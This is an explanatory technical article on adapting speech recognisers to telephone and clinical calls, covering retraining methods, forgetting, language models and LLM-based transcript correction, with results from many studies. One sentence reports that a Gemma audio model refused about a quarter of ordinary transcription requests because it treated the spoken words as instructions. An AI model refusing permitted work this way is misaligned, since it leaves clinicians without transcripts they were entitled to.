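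A recogniser's output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training software calculates a loss, which is high when the recogniser gives the words in the correct transcript a low probability. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The methods below differ in which recordings they use and which weights they change.

### Pooling telephone and wideband speech

A developer who builds a recogniser from scratch can train it on both kinds of speech, as Mac and colleagues did in 2019 with good results on both. In *Channel-Aware Pretraining of Joint Encoder-Decoder Self-Supervised Model for Telephonic-Speech ASR* (2022), Sukhadia and Umesh applied the idea to pretraining, an earlier stage in which a network learns from recordings without transcripts. Software sorts short slices of sound into numbered clusters, and the network learns to predict each slice's number.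 The researchers then fine-tuned each network on 100 hours of transcribed speech of the kind it would be tested on.

| Pretraining audio | WER, Switchboard phone calls | WER, LibriSpeech read speech |
|---|---|---|
| 360 hours of wideband reading | 17.8% | 11.5% |
| 300 hours of phone calls | 16.8% | 12.9% |
| Both | 13.2% | 8.2% |
| Both, with separate clusters for each channel | 12.6% | 7.6% |

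In the last row, phone calls and wideband speech each had their own 500 cluster numbers, so the network had to learn the channel as well as the sound. Pooling brought a much larger gain than this labelling did, but it also roughly doubled the amount of audio, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra audio.

The researchers also reduced read speech and TED talks to 8 kHz. On the read speech, pretraining on wideband read speech still worked better than pretraining on phone calls (13.2 against 14.2 per cent), but on the talks, pretraining on phone calls worked better (17.3 against 18.9 per cent). Matching the speaking style seems to have mattered more than matching the bandwidth. Current recognisers are pretrained on far more audio, so the sizes of these gains are mainly of historical interest.

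### Borrowing telephone speech from outside medicine

A clinic with few transcribed calls can train a recogniser on telephone speech from other sources. *Development of Hybrid ASR Systems for Low Resource Medical Domain Conversational Telephone* (Lüscher, Zeineldeen and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach in HYKIST, the German project on interpreted hospital calls. In these calls, the doctor and patient share one phone in the emergency room, with an interpreter at the other end. The team could set aside only one to five hours of medical conversation for adaptation in Arabic, German and Vietnamese, and none in Ukrainian. They trained the recognisers below entirely on customers' calls to call centres, and added medical terms to the vocabulary for three of the languages.

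| Language | Call-centre speech for training | WER on simulated medical calls |
|---|---|---|
| German | 177 hours | 22.3% |
| Vietnamese | 219 hours | 35.1% |
| Ukrainian | 407 hours | 39.5% |
| Arabic | 786 hours | 40.4% |

Training and test audio were both sampled at 8 kHz, so a bandwidth mismatch can't explain these errors. German had the lowest error rate despite having the least training speech. Lüscher and colleagues attribute this to better transcripts, and to accents and dialects in the other languages. For Arabic, they got better results by leaving the Egyptian calls out of the training speech, because that dialect differed so much from the rest.

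These were older designs, and each test set held only two or three hours of speech, so the error rates are weak evidence of how a current product would perform. They still show that even a large collection of ordinary phone calls can be a poor match for medical calls.

### Simulating telephone damage

Developers can also run transcribed speech through a simulated telephone line. The transcripts stay correct, so the extra training material costs almost nothing to produce.

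Marilign and colleagues continued training the Amharic recogniser that had an error rate of 79.4 per cent on simulated 2G calls. Training on 1,115 hours of varied speech, with simulated damage to 10 per cent of the recordings, cut the rate to 60.7 per cent. Adding speech alone helped more than adding simulated damage alone. Error on the read speech most familiar to the original model rose slightly, from 23.2 to 25.8 per cent.

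The result probably overstates the method's benefit, because the team trained and tested on similar simulations. A large multilingual recogniser, OmniASR-CTC-7B, reached 68.0 per cent on the same test without retraining. Switching to this recogniser would therefore have brought more than half of the improvement, at least on very bad lines.

Retraining may need simulated telephone damage in only some of the clips. In Zolkepli's word-timing experiments, damaging a quarter of the training clips gave about the same benefit as damaging half. Damaging every clip made timing slightly worse on clean speech and brought no further gain on real calls. The average improvement was 4.6 milliseconds on the simulated codecs used in training, but only 1.3 milliseconds on Switchboard's real landline calls.

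One reason may be that the simulation was unrealistic. Zolkepli compared it with 58 real call-centre recordings and found that the real calls carried sound down to about 94 Hz, while the simulated line removed almost everything below 300 Hz. A second simulator, built for call-centre audio, came closer to the real calls. On speech damaged by the second simulator, the timing error was 16.4 milliseconds after training on the simple version and 13.4 milliseconds after training on the second. This test favours the second simulator, but it also shows that training on one kind of damage only partly prepares software for another.

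### Mixing real and simulated calls

*Domain-Adaptive ASR for Telephony AI Agents* (Boonpramuk, Voravuthikunchai and Bunyang, 2026) reports the largest gain, from Botnoi Group, a Thai company that sells voice agents. The company started with a small Nvidia recogniser that it had adapted to Thai. It collected 25 hours of real calls to its own agent, and 52 hours of prompted voice messages that it converted to the μ-law telephone format and mixed with noise. It trained the recogniser on 90 per cent of this material together with 1,593 hours of general Thai.

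Character error on the remaining 10 per cent fell from 23.31 to 9.04 per cent. Before the telephone training, the recogniser's character error on two collections of clean speech was 4.66 and 9.77 per cent, so its error on telephone speech after training was between the two. Google's Chirp 3, which was not trained on these recordings, had an error of 13.42 per cent on the calls.

This was an easier task than transcribing calls to a rural helpline. The callers were consenting participants recruited by the company, and two-thirds of the telephone material began as prompted phrases. The test recordings also came from the same collection as the training recordings, so if some speakers or phrases appear in both, part of the gain comes from the model's familiarity with them. Still, error also fell on one of the clean collections, from 4.66 to 2.87 per cent in the final version, so training on calls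 need not worsen recognition of other speech if the training data includes enough general speech.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA on the helpline calls

Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned IndicWav2Vec only on Gram Vaani calls, without that general speech. They first tried full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the recogniser, and then low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

The weights that LoRA adds act as a small correction to the frozen original ones. If *W* is a table of original weights and *x* the numbers entering it, the output becomes

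*W x* + (*α* ÷ *r*) × *B A x*

*A* and *B* are two narrow tables that hold the new weights. The rank *r* is their width, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a rank of 24, *A* and *B* together hold 48,000 weights, compared with a million in the full table. Chauhan's team set *α* to twice the rank and added such corrections only to parts of the network's attention layers, which combine information from different moments in the recording.

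| Training on all the calls at once | Helpline calls | Kathbath (clean) | FLEURS (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.72% | 11.60% | 18.16% |
| Full fine-tuning | 30.90% | 22.88% | 28.21% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 34.90% | 20.25% | 26.35% |
| LoRA, rank 24 | 34.62% | 21.11% | 26.94% |

Full fine-tuning improved results on the calls by 10.8 points but worsened them on Kathbath by 11.3. This loss of earlier accuracy is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of speech, and the training didn't penalise changes that helped with calls but hurt clean Hindi. LoRA didn't prevent it because, although it kept the original weights, it applied its correction to every recording, including clean ones.

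Forgetting can affect the transcription of calls, because a new caller may have a dialect that was rare in the training calls, or a better line than those callers had. A clinic that only transcribes calls may not care how its recogniser handles someone reading aloud in a quiet room. It could also keep the original recogniser for other recordings, which is easy with LoRA because removing the correction restores the original exactly.

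### Continual updates from corrected transcripts

In practice, a clinic would collect its training material gradually, as staff correct transcripts. Chauhan and colleagues simulated this by splitting the Gram Vaani training calls into batches and updating the LoRA weights after each one. They compared plain updates with two methods meant to limit forgetting.

Replay mixes old recordings into each new batch. The software minimises

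*R* = *γ* × mean of *ℓ*(*x*) over *D* + (1 − *γ*) × mean of *ℓ*(*x*) over *B*

- *R* is the replay loss.
- *D* is the new batch of calls, and *B* is the buffer of stored recordings.
- *x* is one recording with its correct transcript.
- *ℓ*(*x*) is the recogniser's ordinary training loss on that recording.
- *γ* is the share of attention given to new calls, between 0 and 1.

In the best version, each batch had 1,600 new recordings, 300 earlier calls and 300 clean recordings from Kathbath. If each recording counts equally, *γ* is 1,600 ÷ 2,200, or about 0.73. The software chose 60 per cent of the earlier calls from the hard ones, whose loss was more than 1.2 times the batch average, and the rest at random. The clean recordings included equal numbers of men and women and came from Kathbath's training set. The team measured forgetting on different recordings.

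Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no recordings. It adds a penalty for moving weights that seem important:

*E*(*θ*) = (*λ* ÷ 2) × Σᵢ *F*ᵢ × (*θ*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²

*F*ᵢ = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σⱼ |∂ log *P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ) ÷ ∂*θ*ᵢ|

- *E*(*θ*) is the penalty, which the software adds to the ordinary loss.
- *θ* stands for all the LoRA weights, and *θ*ᵢ is the current value of weight number *i*.
- *a*ᵢ is that weight's value after the previous batch.
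- *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.
- *F*ᵢ is the estimated importance of the weight.
- *N* is the number of recordings used for the estimate, *x*ⱼ is recording number *j*, and *y*ⱼ is its correct transcript.
- *P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ) is the probability that the recogniser gives to that transcript.
- ∂ ÷ ∂*θ*ᵢ measures how quickly the quantity changes when the weight moves, and the vertical bars remove any minus sign.
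- Σ means a sum, over the weights in the first formula and over the recordings in the second.

If *λ* is 10 and two weights with importance values of 0.5 and 0.01 each move by 0.1, the penalties are 0.025 and 0.0005, so training will tend to leave the first weight where it was and move the second. EWC normally squares the slopes in *F*, but Chauhan's team used their absolute values so that a few very noisy calls would not dominate the estimate. A *λ* of 1,000 or more practically stopped the recogniser from adapting, and 10 worked best.

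| Updates in batches | Helpline calls | Kathbath (clean) | FLEURS (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35.02% | 17.41% | 23.17% |
| Replay of earlier calls | 34.24% | 15.06% | 21.09% |
| Replay of earlier calls and clean speech | 34.11% | 14.27% | 20.36% |
| EWC | 34.55% | 16.36% | 22.20% |
| Both kinds of replay, plus EWC | 34.66% | 14.15% | 20.27% |

All five methods reached about the same accuracy on the calls. Replay with clean speech closed about a quarter of the original gap between Kathbath and the calls. Plain updates worsened results on Kathbath by 5.81 points, and replay reduced that loss to 2.67 points. Adding elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced the loss by another 0.12 points but worsened results on the calls by 0.55 points, so it does not seem worthwhile.

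### Why replay protected old skills better

Replay tests the recogniser on stored clean recordings during every update. If a change to the weights makes it worse at one of them, the loss rises immediately and training pushes against the change. The weights can still move a long way, as long as together they work for both clean and telephone speech. EWC measures only how far each weight has moved, so it can block a harmless change or allow many small changes that do harm together. Chauhan and colleagues call EWC "acoustically blind" for a similar reason.

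A more basic problem is that their version of EWC appears to have estimated each weight's importance from the training batches, which without replay contained only telephone calls. A weight that mattered for clean Hindi but not for the calls would have had little protection. Estimating importance from Kathbath might have worked better, so this result is weak evidence against EWC in general.

Most of replay's benefit didn't depend on the clean recordings, though. Replaying earlier calls alone reduced the damage to performance on Kathbath from 5.81 to 3.46 points, three-quarters of the improvement achieved when clean speech was included. Perhaps the older calls stopped each update from fitting too closely to the speakers in the latest batch. The updates without replay also used a lower LoRA rank and larger batches of new calls, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

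Chauhan's team ran every method three times with different random starting points. EWC's error on Kathbath had a standard deviation of 1.04 points across runs, compared with 0.02 for replay with clean speech. EWC appears to be worse than replay with clean speech, but the evidence that it is worse than replay of calls alone is weaker.

### Why 1,300 hours of Korean speech helped so little

Yoon (2026), in *Optimizing whisper for Korean telemedicine*, fine-tuned Whisper large-v3-turbo on far more material, about 1,300 hours of Korean speech from doctors, nurses and patients in 1,272,630 audio files. For patients, word error fell from 22.92 to 22.42 per cent, or one fewer wrong word in every 200, and character error fell from 5.32 to 4.98 per cent. The improvement was significant for patients and doctors, but with so many recordings even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

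Yoon's abstract does not establish that this audio ever crossed a telephone line. It gives the aim as transcribing hospital telephone consultations, but describes a public corpus of telemedicine interactions, standardised to 16 kHz. That sampling rate is equally consistent with an upsampled call and a studio recording. Actors or volunteers may well have made the recordings, since real patients' calls are hard to share and a public release of over a million of them would be remarkable.

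If the audio was clean, the small gain makes sense. Whisper already got about 95 per cent of the patients' characters right, compared with 81 per cent for IndicWav2Vec on the helpline calls, so training had much less mismatch to remove.

Some of the remaining error may come from spacing rather than from the audio. The word error rate was more than four times the character error rate, and Yoon explains that word endings and spacing inflate word errors in Korean. A misplaced space can turn correctly recognised speech into two wrong words. Fine-tuning can normally teach a recogniser the transcribers' spacing, so if spacing was the main problem, the transcripts may have been spaced inconsistently. Conservative training settings could also have kept the gain small.

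Korean is unlikely to be the obstacle, because Oh et al. (2023) found that fine-tuning Whisper on Korean speech significantly reduced its character error rate, although the model got worse at English. For a clinic, the main lesson of Yoon's result is that the number of hours doesn't predict the gain. Before paying for a thousand hours, a clinic could run a test on a few hours of its own calls to see whether there is much mismatch to remove.

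### What limits retraining in a clinic

A clinic whose recordings must stay on site can retrain on its own computers. Chauhan and colleagues used two laptops with entry-level graphics chips, and one batch took 25 to 30 minutes on the faster laptop and 50 to 60 on the slower one. *Efficient domain-adaptation of Whisper on resource constrained devices* (2026) reports running LoRA-adapted versions of Whisper offline on mobile devices, with the option of switching between versions for different subjects. Its largest gains were on speech that follows a template.

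Keeping recordings on site does not fully guarantee privacy. Chauhan's team did not test whether someone with the adapted weights could work out whose calls were used to train them, so clinics should be wary of sharing those weights. Replay also requires a clinic to keep some old calls. Where rules require early deletion, the clinic could try replaying only public read speech, which the team did not test either.

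Correct transcripts are probably harder to find than computing power. A batch of 1,600 new recordings contains a little over four hours of speech. Transcribing it at the pace of IBM's careful transcribers in 2017 would take at least 50 hours, although correcting a machine's draft should be quicker. Chauhan and colleagues used existing transcripts, and they acknowledge that an understaffed rural clinic might supply few corrections, or supply them late. The corrections also need to be accurate, because if a busy nurse overlooks "sixty" where the patient said "fifty", the next update will train the recogniser to repeat the mistake.

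Very small amounts of speech may not help. In *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026), a first attempt to fine-tune Whisper on ten hours or less per language made it worse. Better settings lowered the error rate from 29.7 to 26.0 per cent, but this improvement did not meet the study's threshold for significance. Written text can help a little when transcribed audio is scarce, although it can't prepare a recogniser for the sound of a bad line. In *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation* (2026), adapting a recogniser to banking conversations with text, alone or mixed with some transcribed audio, improved accuracy on those conversations with less forgetting than using transcribed audio alone.

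Each update can also undo part of an earlier one. After their successful telephone training, Boonpramuk and colleagues trained the Thai recogniser on 104 hours of names and addresses spoken over the phone. Character error on names and addresses fell from 16.98 to 3.78 per cent, but error on general calls rose from 9.04 to 10.89 per cent. The training data for that update included general Thai speech, but apparently not the earlier calls. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) cites an example in which fine-tuning Whisper on 12 hours of Irish raised its error on read English from 3.7 to 8.8 per cent. Such a loss would matter to a clinic whose callers speak more than one language.

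Tests on short, tidy clips would not reveal some kinds of forgetting. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) describes a LoRA-adapted Whisper that had lost its ability to recognise silence. When given silent audio, the original model put the probability that it contained no speech above 90 per cent, while the adapted model put it at 8.8 per cent. The adapted model filled silences with common phrases from its training, such as the German for "I have". Its training clips had started almost immediately with speech, while the test clips began with an average of about two seconds of silence.

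Telephone recordings make this failure more likely, because each party's channel is silent while the other talks. In the real call-centre recordings that Zolkepli measured, a typical speaker's channel contained speech only 38 per cent of the time. Cutting the opening silences to 0.3 seconds lowered the Swiss German model's word error rate from 30.47 to 27.34 per cent. Training it to imitate the original model's outputs as well as the new transcripts left no invented phrases in 5,750 test clips.

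A clinic that updates its recogniser should therefore keep a fixed set of test recordings that it never uses for training. The set should include recent and older calls, different languages and long silences. The clinic can test the recogniser on this set after each update and return to the previous weights if the results get worse for any group of recordings.

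## Can linguistic context supply what the line removed?

Linguistic context can supply a missing word when the rest of the sentence, or something known about the caller, makes that word much more likely than the alternatives. It helps little when two words are equally plausible, as two doses of the same drug often are. On the Hindi helpline calls, a simple language model cut the word error rate by 6.5 points, nearly as much as retraining did. But using a large language model to correct the transcripts of 18 real clinical calls in France barely changed the error rate.

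Denoising and bandwidth extension can't add information about the words, but context from outside the call, such as a patient's prescription list, can.

### The decoding rule

One rule describes how a recogniser chooses its transcript:

chosen words = the *W* that maximises *P*(*A* | *W*) × *P*(*W*)

Here *A* is the audio and *W* is any candidate sequence of words. *P*(*A* | *W*) is the probability of the audio if the caller said *W*, and *P*(*W*) is the probability of *W* before considering the audio.

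"Fifteen" and "fifty" differ mainly in their stress and in the final "n". Both cues usually survive on a clean narrowband line, but a lost packet or a burst of noise can hide them. If a caller says "fifteen milligrams" and a gap falls on the end of the number, the remaining sound may fit "fifty" slightly better.

In one call the drug is mirtazapine, an antidepressant usually sold in tablets of 15, 30 and 45 milligrams. In another it is prednisolone, a steroid that doctors prescribe at a wide range of doses, including 15 and 50 milligrams. The probabilities below are invented and cover only 15 and 50.

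| | Mirtazapine, "fifteen" | Mirtazapine, "fifty" | Prednisolone, "fifteen" | Prednisolone, "fifty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P*(*A* \| *W*) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *P*(*W*) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.392 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Share of the total | 97% | 3% | 40% | 60% |

For mirtazapine, context outweighs the damaged sound and the transcript shows the right dose. For prednisolone, context favours neither dose, so the recogniser relies on the sound and writes "fifty". On these numbers, "fifty" has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, but the prednisolone transcript looks as certain as the mirtazapine one.

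Context can also cause an error. Suppose another caller has taken fifty milligrams of mirtazapine by mistake, and says so clearly enough for the sound to favour "fifty" by 10 to 1. The usual doses favour "fifteen" by 49 to 1, so the combined odds favour "fifteen" by nearly 5 to 1, and the recogniser writes "fifteen". Context biases a transcript towards what callers usually say, which is a problem in clinical calls because people often ring a clinic when something unusual has happened.

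### A language model on the helpline calls

Chauhan and colleagues tested a 4-gram language model on the Gram Vaani calls. Such a model estimates the probability of each word from the three words before it, using counts from a collection of text. In "fifteen milligrams of mirtazapine", the number is just close enough to the drug name to affect its estimated probability, but it would be too far away if there were one more word between them.

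The team added this model to IndicWav2Vec before and after retraining. They updated the replay version below in batches, with earlier calls and clean speech mixed in.

| Recogniser | WER without language model | WER with language model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 41.72% | 35.21% | 6.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all calls at once | 34.90% | 31.06% | 3.8 |
| LoRA with replay | 34.11% | 30.32% | 3.8 |
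| Full fine-tuning | 30.90% | 29.03% | 1.9 |

The language model alone gained 6.5 points, retraining with replay alone gained 7.6, and the two together gained 11.4. The separate gains add up to 14.1 points, about 2.7 more than the combined gain, presumably because both methods can fix some of the same errors.

The language model helped least after full fine-tuning, probably in part because a recogniser trained on transcribed calls learns some of the callers' usual phrases as well as the sound of the line. If so, part of what Chauhan's team calls acoustic adaptation is linguistic adaptation.

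The team concludes that the core mismatch is acoustic and that language models alone can't resolve it. This language model didn't resolve it, as the error rate was still 35.21 per cent, or more than one error for every three words. But retraining with replay left an error rate of 34.11 per cent, only 1.1 points lower, so by that standard retraining alone doesn't resolve the mismatch either.

The experiment doesn't establish that the core problem is acoustic. A language model can correct a wrong word whether the line, a dialect or a mumble caused it, so the improvement doesn't show what caused the remaining errors. The team tested only one small language model, and only on the calls. It would probably have lowered the error rate on clean Hindi too, so a fair comparison would set the 35.21 per cent against a clean-speech score with the same language model, not against the 11.60 per cent that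 IndicWav2Vec reached without it.

In a Dutch experiment, adding a language model helped more than retraining. For *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer*, Folkertsma, Tienkamp and colleagues (2026) recorded 11 patients reading aloud in a sound booth after tongue or jaw surgery. They tested MMS, a multilingual recogniser from Meta, with and without a 5-gram language model, which predicts each word from the previous four.

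| Recogniser | Without language model | With language model |
|---|---|---|
| MMS, not retrained | 44.5% | 29.1% |
| MMS, retrained on the other speakers | 35.1% | 19.3% |

On the Dutch recordings, the language model alone gained 15.4 points, retraining alone gained 9.4, and both together gained 25.2, which is close to the sum of the separate gains. The patients' speech was unclear, but it was recorded clearly, and they were reading news headlines and short stories, which are easier to predict than a worried caller's next sentence. The Dutch result therefore can't show how much a language model would help with a phone call, but it does show that the balance between the two methods on Gram Vaani isn't a general rule.

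Both experiments used recognisers with little built-in linguistic knowledge. Whisper has a good deal, so a clinic already using it would probably gain less from adding a small language model.

### Large language models as correctors

A large language model can use much more context than the last few words. Usually, software sends it the finished transcript with an instruction to correct the mistakes. The model doesn't receive the audio and can't tell which words the recogniser was unsure about.

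Folkertsma and colleagues tried this with three models from OpenAI, which gave similar results. The table shows the error rates for GPT-4o.

| Recogniser | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, not retrained | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Whisper, retrained on patients | 19.6% | 15.5% |
| MMS, not retrained | 44.5% | 35.3% |
| MMS, retrained on all speakers | 35.1% | 19.7% |

Correction cut errors by 21 to 26 per cent in relative terms for the retrained recognisers and by 10 per cent for the others. Folkertsma and colleagues suggest that a sentence with fewer errors is easier to repair. This can't fully explain the difference for Whisper, because the error rates of its two versions were only about 2 points apart before correction. Retraining may also have changed the kind of mistakes Whisper made, leaving more that were close enough for a reader to guess the intended words.

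GPT-4o did no better than the much simpler 5-gram model. With the retrained MMS, the error rate was 19.7 per cent using GPT-4o and 19.3 per cent using the 5-gram model. With the original MMS, the 5-gram model's error rate was 6 points lower than GPT-4o's. The 5-gram model is applied during recognition, when candidate words can still be compared with the audio, but GPT-4o had only the final text. Using both reduced the retrained MMS's error rate to 16.7 per cent.

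The test sentences also included *The North Wind and the Sun*, a fable that phoneticians have long used as a standard text. The language models' training data may therefore have contained some of the test sentences.

A Korean study reports a larger improvement, but much of it comes from correcting spelling. For *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition* (2026), Oh, Hwangbo and colleagues had four nurses read 23,652 cancer-ward notes aloud in a quiet room. Korean nurses mix English medical terms into Korean sentences, and OpenAI's recogniser often wrote those terms in Korean letters. For example, it spelled out the sound of "portable" correctly in Korean, which counted as an error because the original note had the English word.

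The team made a dictionary of 1,070 such spellings and applied it before asking a language model to correct the rest. These are the character error rates with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the corrector.

| Processing | All notes | Notes that mention a drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 32.3% |
| Language model only | 14.9% | 16.2% |
| Dictionary, then language model | 8.2% | 8.4% |

The dictionary nearly halved the error that remained after the language model was applied, which is a good reason to give software a list of the right terms instead of relying on its general knowledge. It is weak evidence that context can recover a lost sound, because in many of these cases the sound was never lost. The team also built the dictionary from 1,000 of the test notes, although these were only 4 per cent of the test set. Even after both steps, the word error rate was 25.9 per cent, partly because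 of irregular Korean spacing.

Correction can also make a good transcript worse. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to correct transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. Correction lowered the word error rate of transcripts from Microsoft's Azure recogniser from 18.4 to 12.2 per cent, but raised that of Gemini's own transcripts from 9.3 to 10.4 per cent. On a second collection, from Intron Health, it raised the error rate of Gemini's transcripts from 10.2 to 12.9 per cent.

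This result seems to conflict with the Dutch finding that correction helped the better recognisers more. The two are consistent if a corrector helps mainly when it has information that the recogniser lacks. GPT-4o could use a wider knowledge of Dutch to correct MMS's transcripts, but Gemini had little to add to its own transcript, and every unnecessary edit risked a new error.

### Context supplied with the audio

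Some newer models take audio and written instructions together, so a clinic could describe the patient before asking for a transcript. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these models on 11,218 recordings of people with dysarthria, a speech impairment caused by poor muscle control. The instructions ranged from a simple request for a transcript to one that included the speaker's diagnosis and a clinician's ratings of features such as breathiness and imprecise consonants.

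The extra detail made almost no difference to four of the ten models and made five worse. The other, Audio Flamingo 3, seemed to improve, but only because without detailed instructions it had been describing the audio instead of transcribing it. One version of Google's Gemma refused about a quarter of the requests when given a clinical description, because it treated the recorded words as instructions.

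To test whether the models were using the clinical details, the team replaced the speaker's description with another speaker's. On the two models they tested this way, the right description did no better than the wrong one. Unrelated text of the same length did almost as much harm as the descriptions, but extra instructions about transcription did less. Irrelevant text alone seems to have made the models less accurate.

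Retraining removed the harm but added little benefit from context. One model, Voxtral-Small, had a word error rate of 13.9 per cent before retraining and 6.7 per cent after retraining on audio alone. A version trained with clinical descriptions reached 6.6 per cent, which was not significantly different statistically from the audio-only version. The model still gave equivalent results with right and wrong descriptions.

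Moure and colleagues found a larger benefit on the hardest recordings. Where the audio-only version got more than 40 per cent of the words wrong, the description lowered Voxtral-Small's error by 11.7 points. Some of this may be chance, because recordings that one version happens to transcribe badly tend to score better with a slightly different version, with or without useful context. The team also selected these recordings by checking them against the correct transcripts, which a clinic wouldn't have.

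The descriptions covered how a person speaks, not what they were likely to talk about, so the study provides little evidence about the value of a drug list. But *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a preregistered study, also found no detectable effect from context in a prompt on a different kind of recording, a working collection of oral-history interviews.

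### Correction on real clinical calls

None of these studies of large language models used telephone calls. Marie, Bertin and colleagues (2026) ran the one test on real clinical calls, in *Iterative LLM-based improvement for French Clinical Interview Transcription and Speaker Diarization*.

The study used 18 calls, totalling six and a half hours, in which psychiatric nurses followed up with patients after a suicide attempt. Whisper large-v3 made the first transcript, and separate software labelled the speakers. Qwen3-Next-80B, a language model that can run on a hospital's own computer, then alternated between working out who was speaking and correcting the words.

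| Measure on the telephone calls | Before | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 30.03% | 29.99% |
| Right word, wrong speaker | 12.4% | 9.6% |

The calls contain 66,144 words, so the fall in word error is only about 26 words. The improvement was this small even though the language model's instructions included a list of Whisper's common mistakes in French medical speech, such as a garbled phrase for "epileptic seizure", which the team had drawn from the same recordings. Running up to nine passes did not reduce word error any further.

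The telephone is unlikely to be the reason correction didn't help. On ten consultations recorded in a hospital room, the word error rate was 32.67 per cent before correction and 32.68 per cent after it. Some of the errors may have been impossible to fix from the text, because the reference transcripts kept every hesitation and false start, and Whisper leaves some of them out.

The language model can make useful corrections without changing the error rate, though. In one of the hospital consultations, an anaesthesiologist asked whether the patient had ever had abnormal bleeding. Whisper transcribed "saignements" (bleeding) as "saluements", which isn't a standard French word, and the language model restored the correct word. Identifying more of the speakers correctly is also useful, because "no" means something different from a nurse than from a patient. But with 18 calls and many versions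 of the method, even the improvement in identifying speakers needs to be confirmed on other recordings.

### How a fluent correction can hide an error

A language model that corrects a transcript without the audio can turn an obvious error into one that a reader could easily miss. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal treatment, and Whisper transcribed it as "oxyconosol". A nurse who read that word would probably stop and check it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only the text, changed it to "oxycontin", a brand of opioid painkiller.

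The word error rate didn't register the change, because one wrong word had replaced another. It can also conceal damage elsewhere in a transcript, since it depends only on the balance:

change in errors = words damaged − words repaired + change in inserted words

If a corrector repairs 20 words and damages 20 others, and the number of inserted words stays the same, the error rate doesn't change. Kudryavtsev and colleagues therefore counted repairs and damage separately. The figures below come from 284 clips of English medical dictation, with Gemini correcting Whisper's transcripts.

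| Measure | Text only | Text and audio |
|---|---|---|
| WER before and after correction | 16.06% → 16.11% | 16.06% → 14.54% |
| Share of words repaired | 2.06% | 3.31% |
| Correct transcripts that gained an error | 13.8% | 6.9% |

When Gemini revised transcripts without the audio, it left the error rate almost unchanged but introduced mistakes into about one in seven of the transcripts that had been correct. It did much the same to its own drafts, introducing mistakes into 12.8 per cent of the correct ones without the audio and 2.3 per cent with it. In one of them, it changed the correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

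These rates are rough because they include harmless spelling changes and rest on a small number of correct transcripts. The two versions of Gemini also had different instructions, although the text-only instructions were stricter about leaving good text alone. Voxtral-Small didn't show the same pattern. It seldom changed anything when it corrected its own drafts from the text alone, so the danger depends on how freely a model edits.

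Including the audio did not always improve correction. Text-only correction changed "forxa" to Forxiga, a diabetes drug, but Gemini missed this error when given the audio. However, only the version with audio corrected "see you soon" to "seizure".

None of these recordings came through a telephone, and a poor line would give the corrector less usable audio to check the transcript against. In a separate test on 250 clips of synthetic Russian speech, adding echo and heavy noise raised the error rate of correction with audio from 2.19 to 6.02 per cent. Correction without audio had higher error rates in both conditions, 5.03 and 8.91 per cent, so even poor audio seems worth supplying.

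The same mistake can happen with other kinds of word. Suppose a caller says "I've no pain" and the recogniser writes "I've know pain". A corrector might change this to "I've known pain", which is grammatical but removes the negation. If it changes an unusual surname to a common one, the note could match another patient's record. When it corrects a dose, its only evidence may be which number is more common. Moure and colleagues call this kind of failure "hallucinated correction" and warn that making speech more fluent can change its meaning.

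### Narrower ways to use context

A clinic can get some of the benefit with less of this risk by limiting what context can change. The best-established method is contextual biasing, which gives the recogniser a list of words and raises their probability while the recogniser is still comparing candidates with the audio. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Low-Resource Sinhala* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which biasing cut the error rate on named entities by 68 per cent without affecting other words.

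Suppose a caller says "oxiconazole" and the sound favours it over "OxyContin" by 4 to 1, but ordinary usage favours the better-known "OxyContin" by 20 to 1. (These odds are also invented.) The combined odds are 5 to 1 for "OxyContin", so the recogniser writes that. If the clinic's list makes "oxiconazole" ten times as likely, the odds become 2 to 1 in its favour, and the recogniser writes the correct name.

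If that boost is too large, the transcript can include a drug that nobody mentioned. Suppose another caller with the same list says "OxyContin", and the sound favours it by 4 to 1. With a tenfold boost for "oxiconazole", "OxyContin" still wins by 8 to 1. With a thousandfold boost, "oxiconazole" wins by more than 12 to 1 and wrongly appears in the transcript. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* describes such false insertions as a known fault of the method, which developers have tried to counter from the beginning.

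Lists can now be long enough to hold every drug that a clinic might prescribe. *BR-ASR* (Gong, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used lists of up to 200,000 entries. Its system first searches the list for entries that resemble the sound, then passes about 20 to the recogniser. On read English, expanding the list to its full size raised the overall word error rate by only 0.3 points and the error on listed words by 2.9 points. Drug names that sound alike would be a harder test, especially on a phone line.

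A test can overstate how well this method works if the list contains only words that the speaker is known to have said. One of the test sets in *TurboBias 2.0* (2026) therefore comes with two lists, a short one for each clip and a longer one from the whole recording, which includes plausible words that aren't spoken in the clip. A clinic should test with the longer kind of list, because it can't know in advance which drugs a caller will mention.

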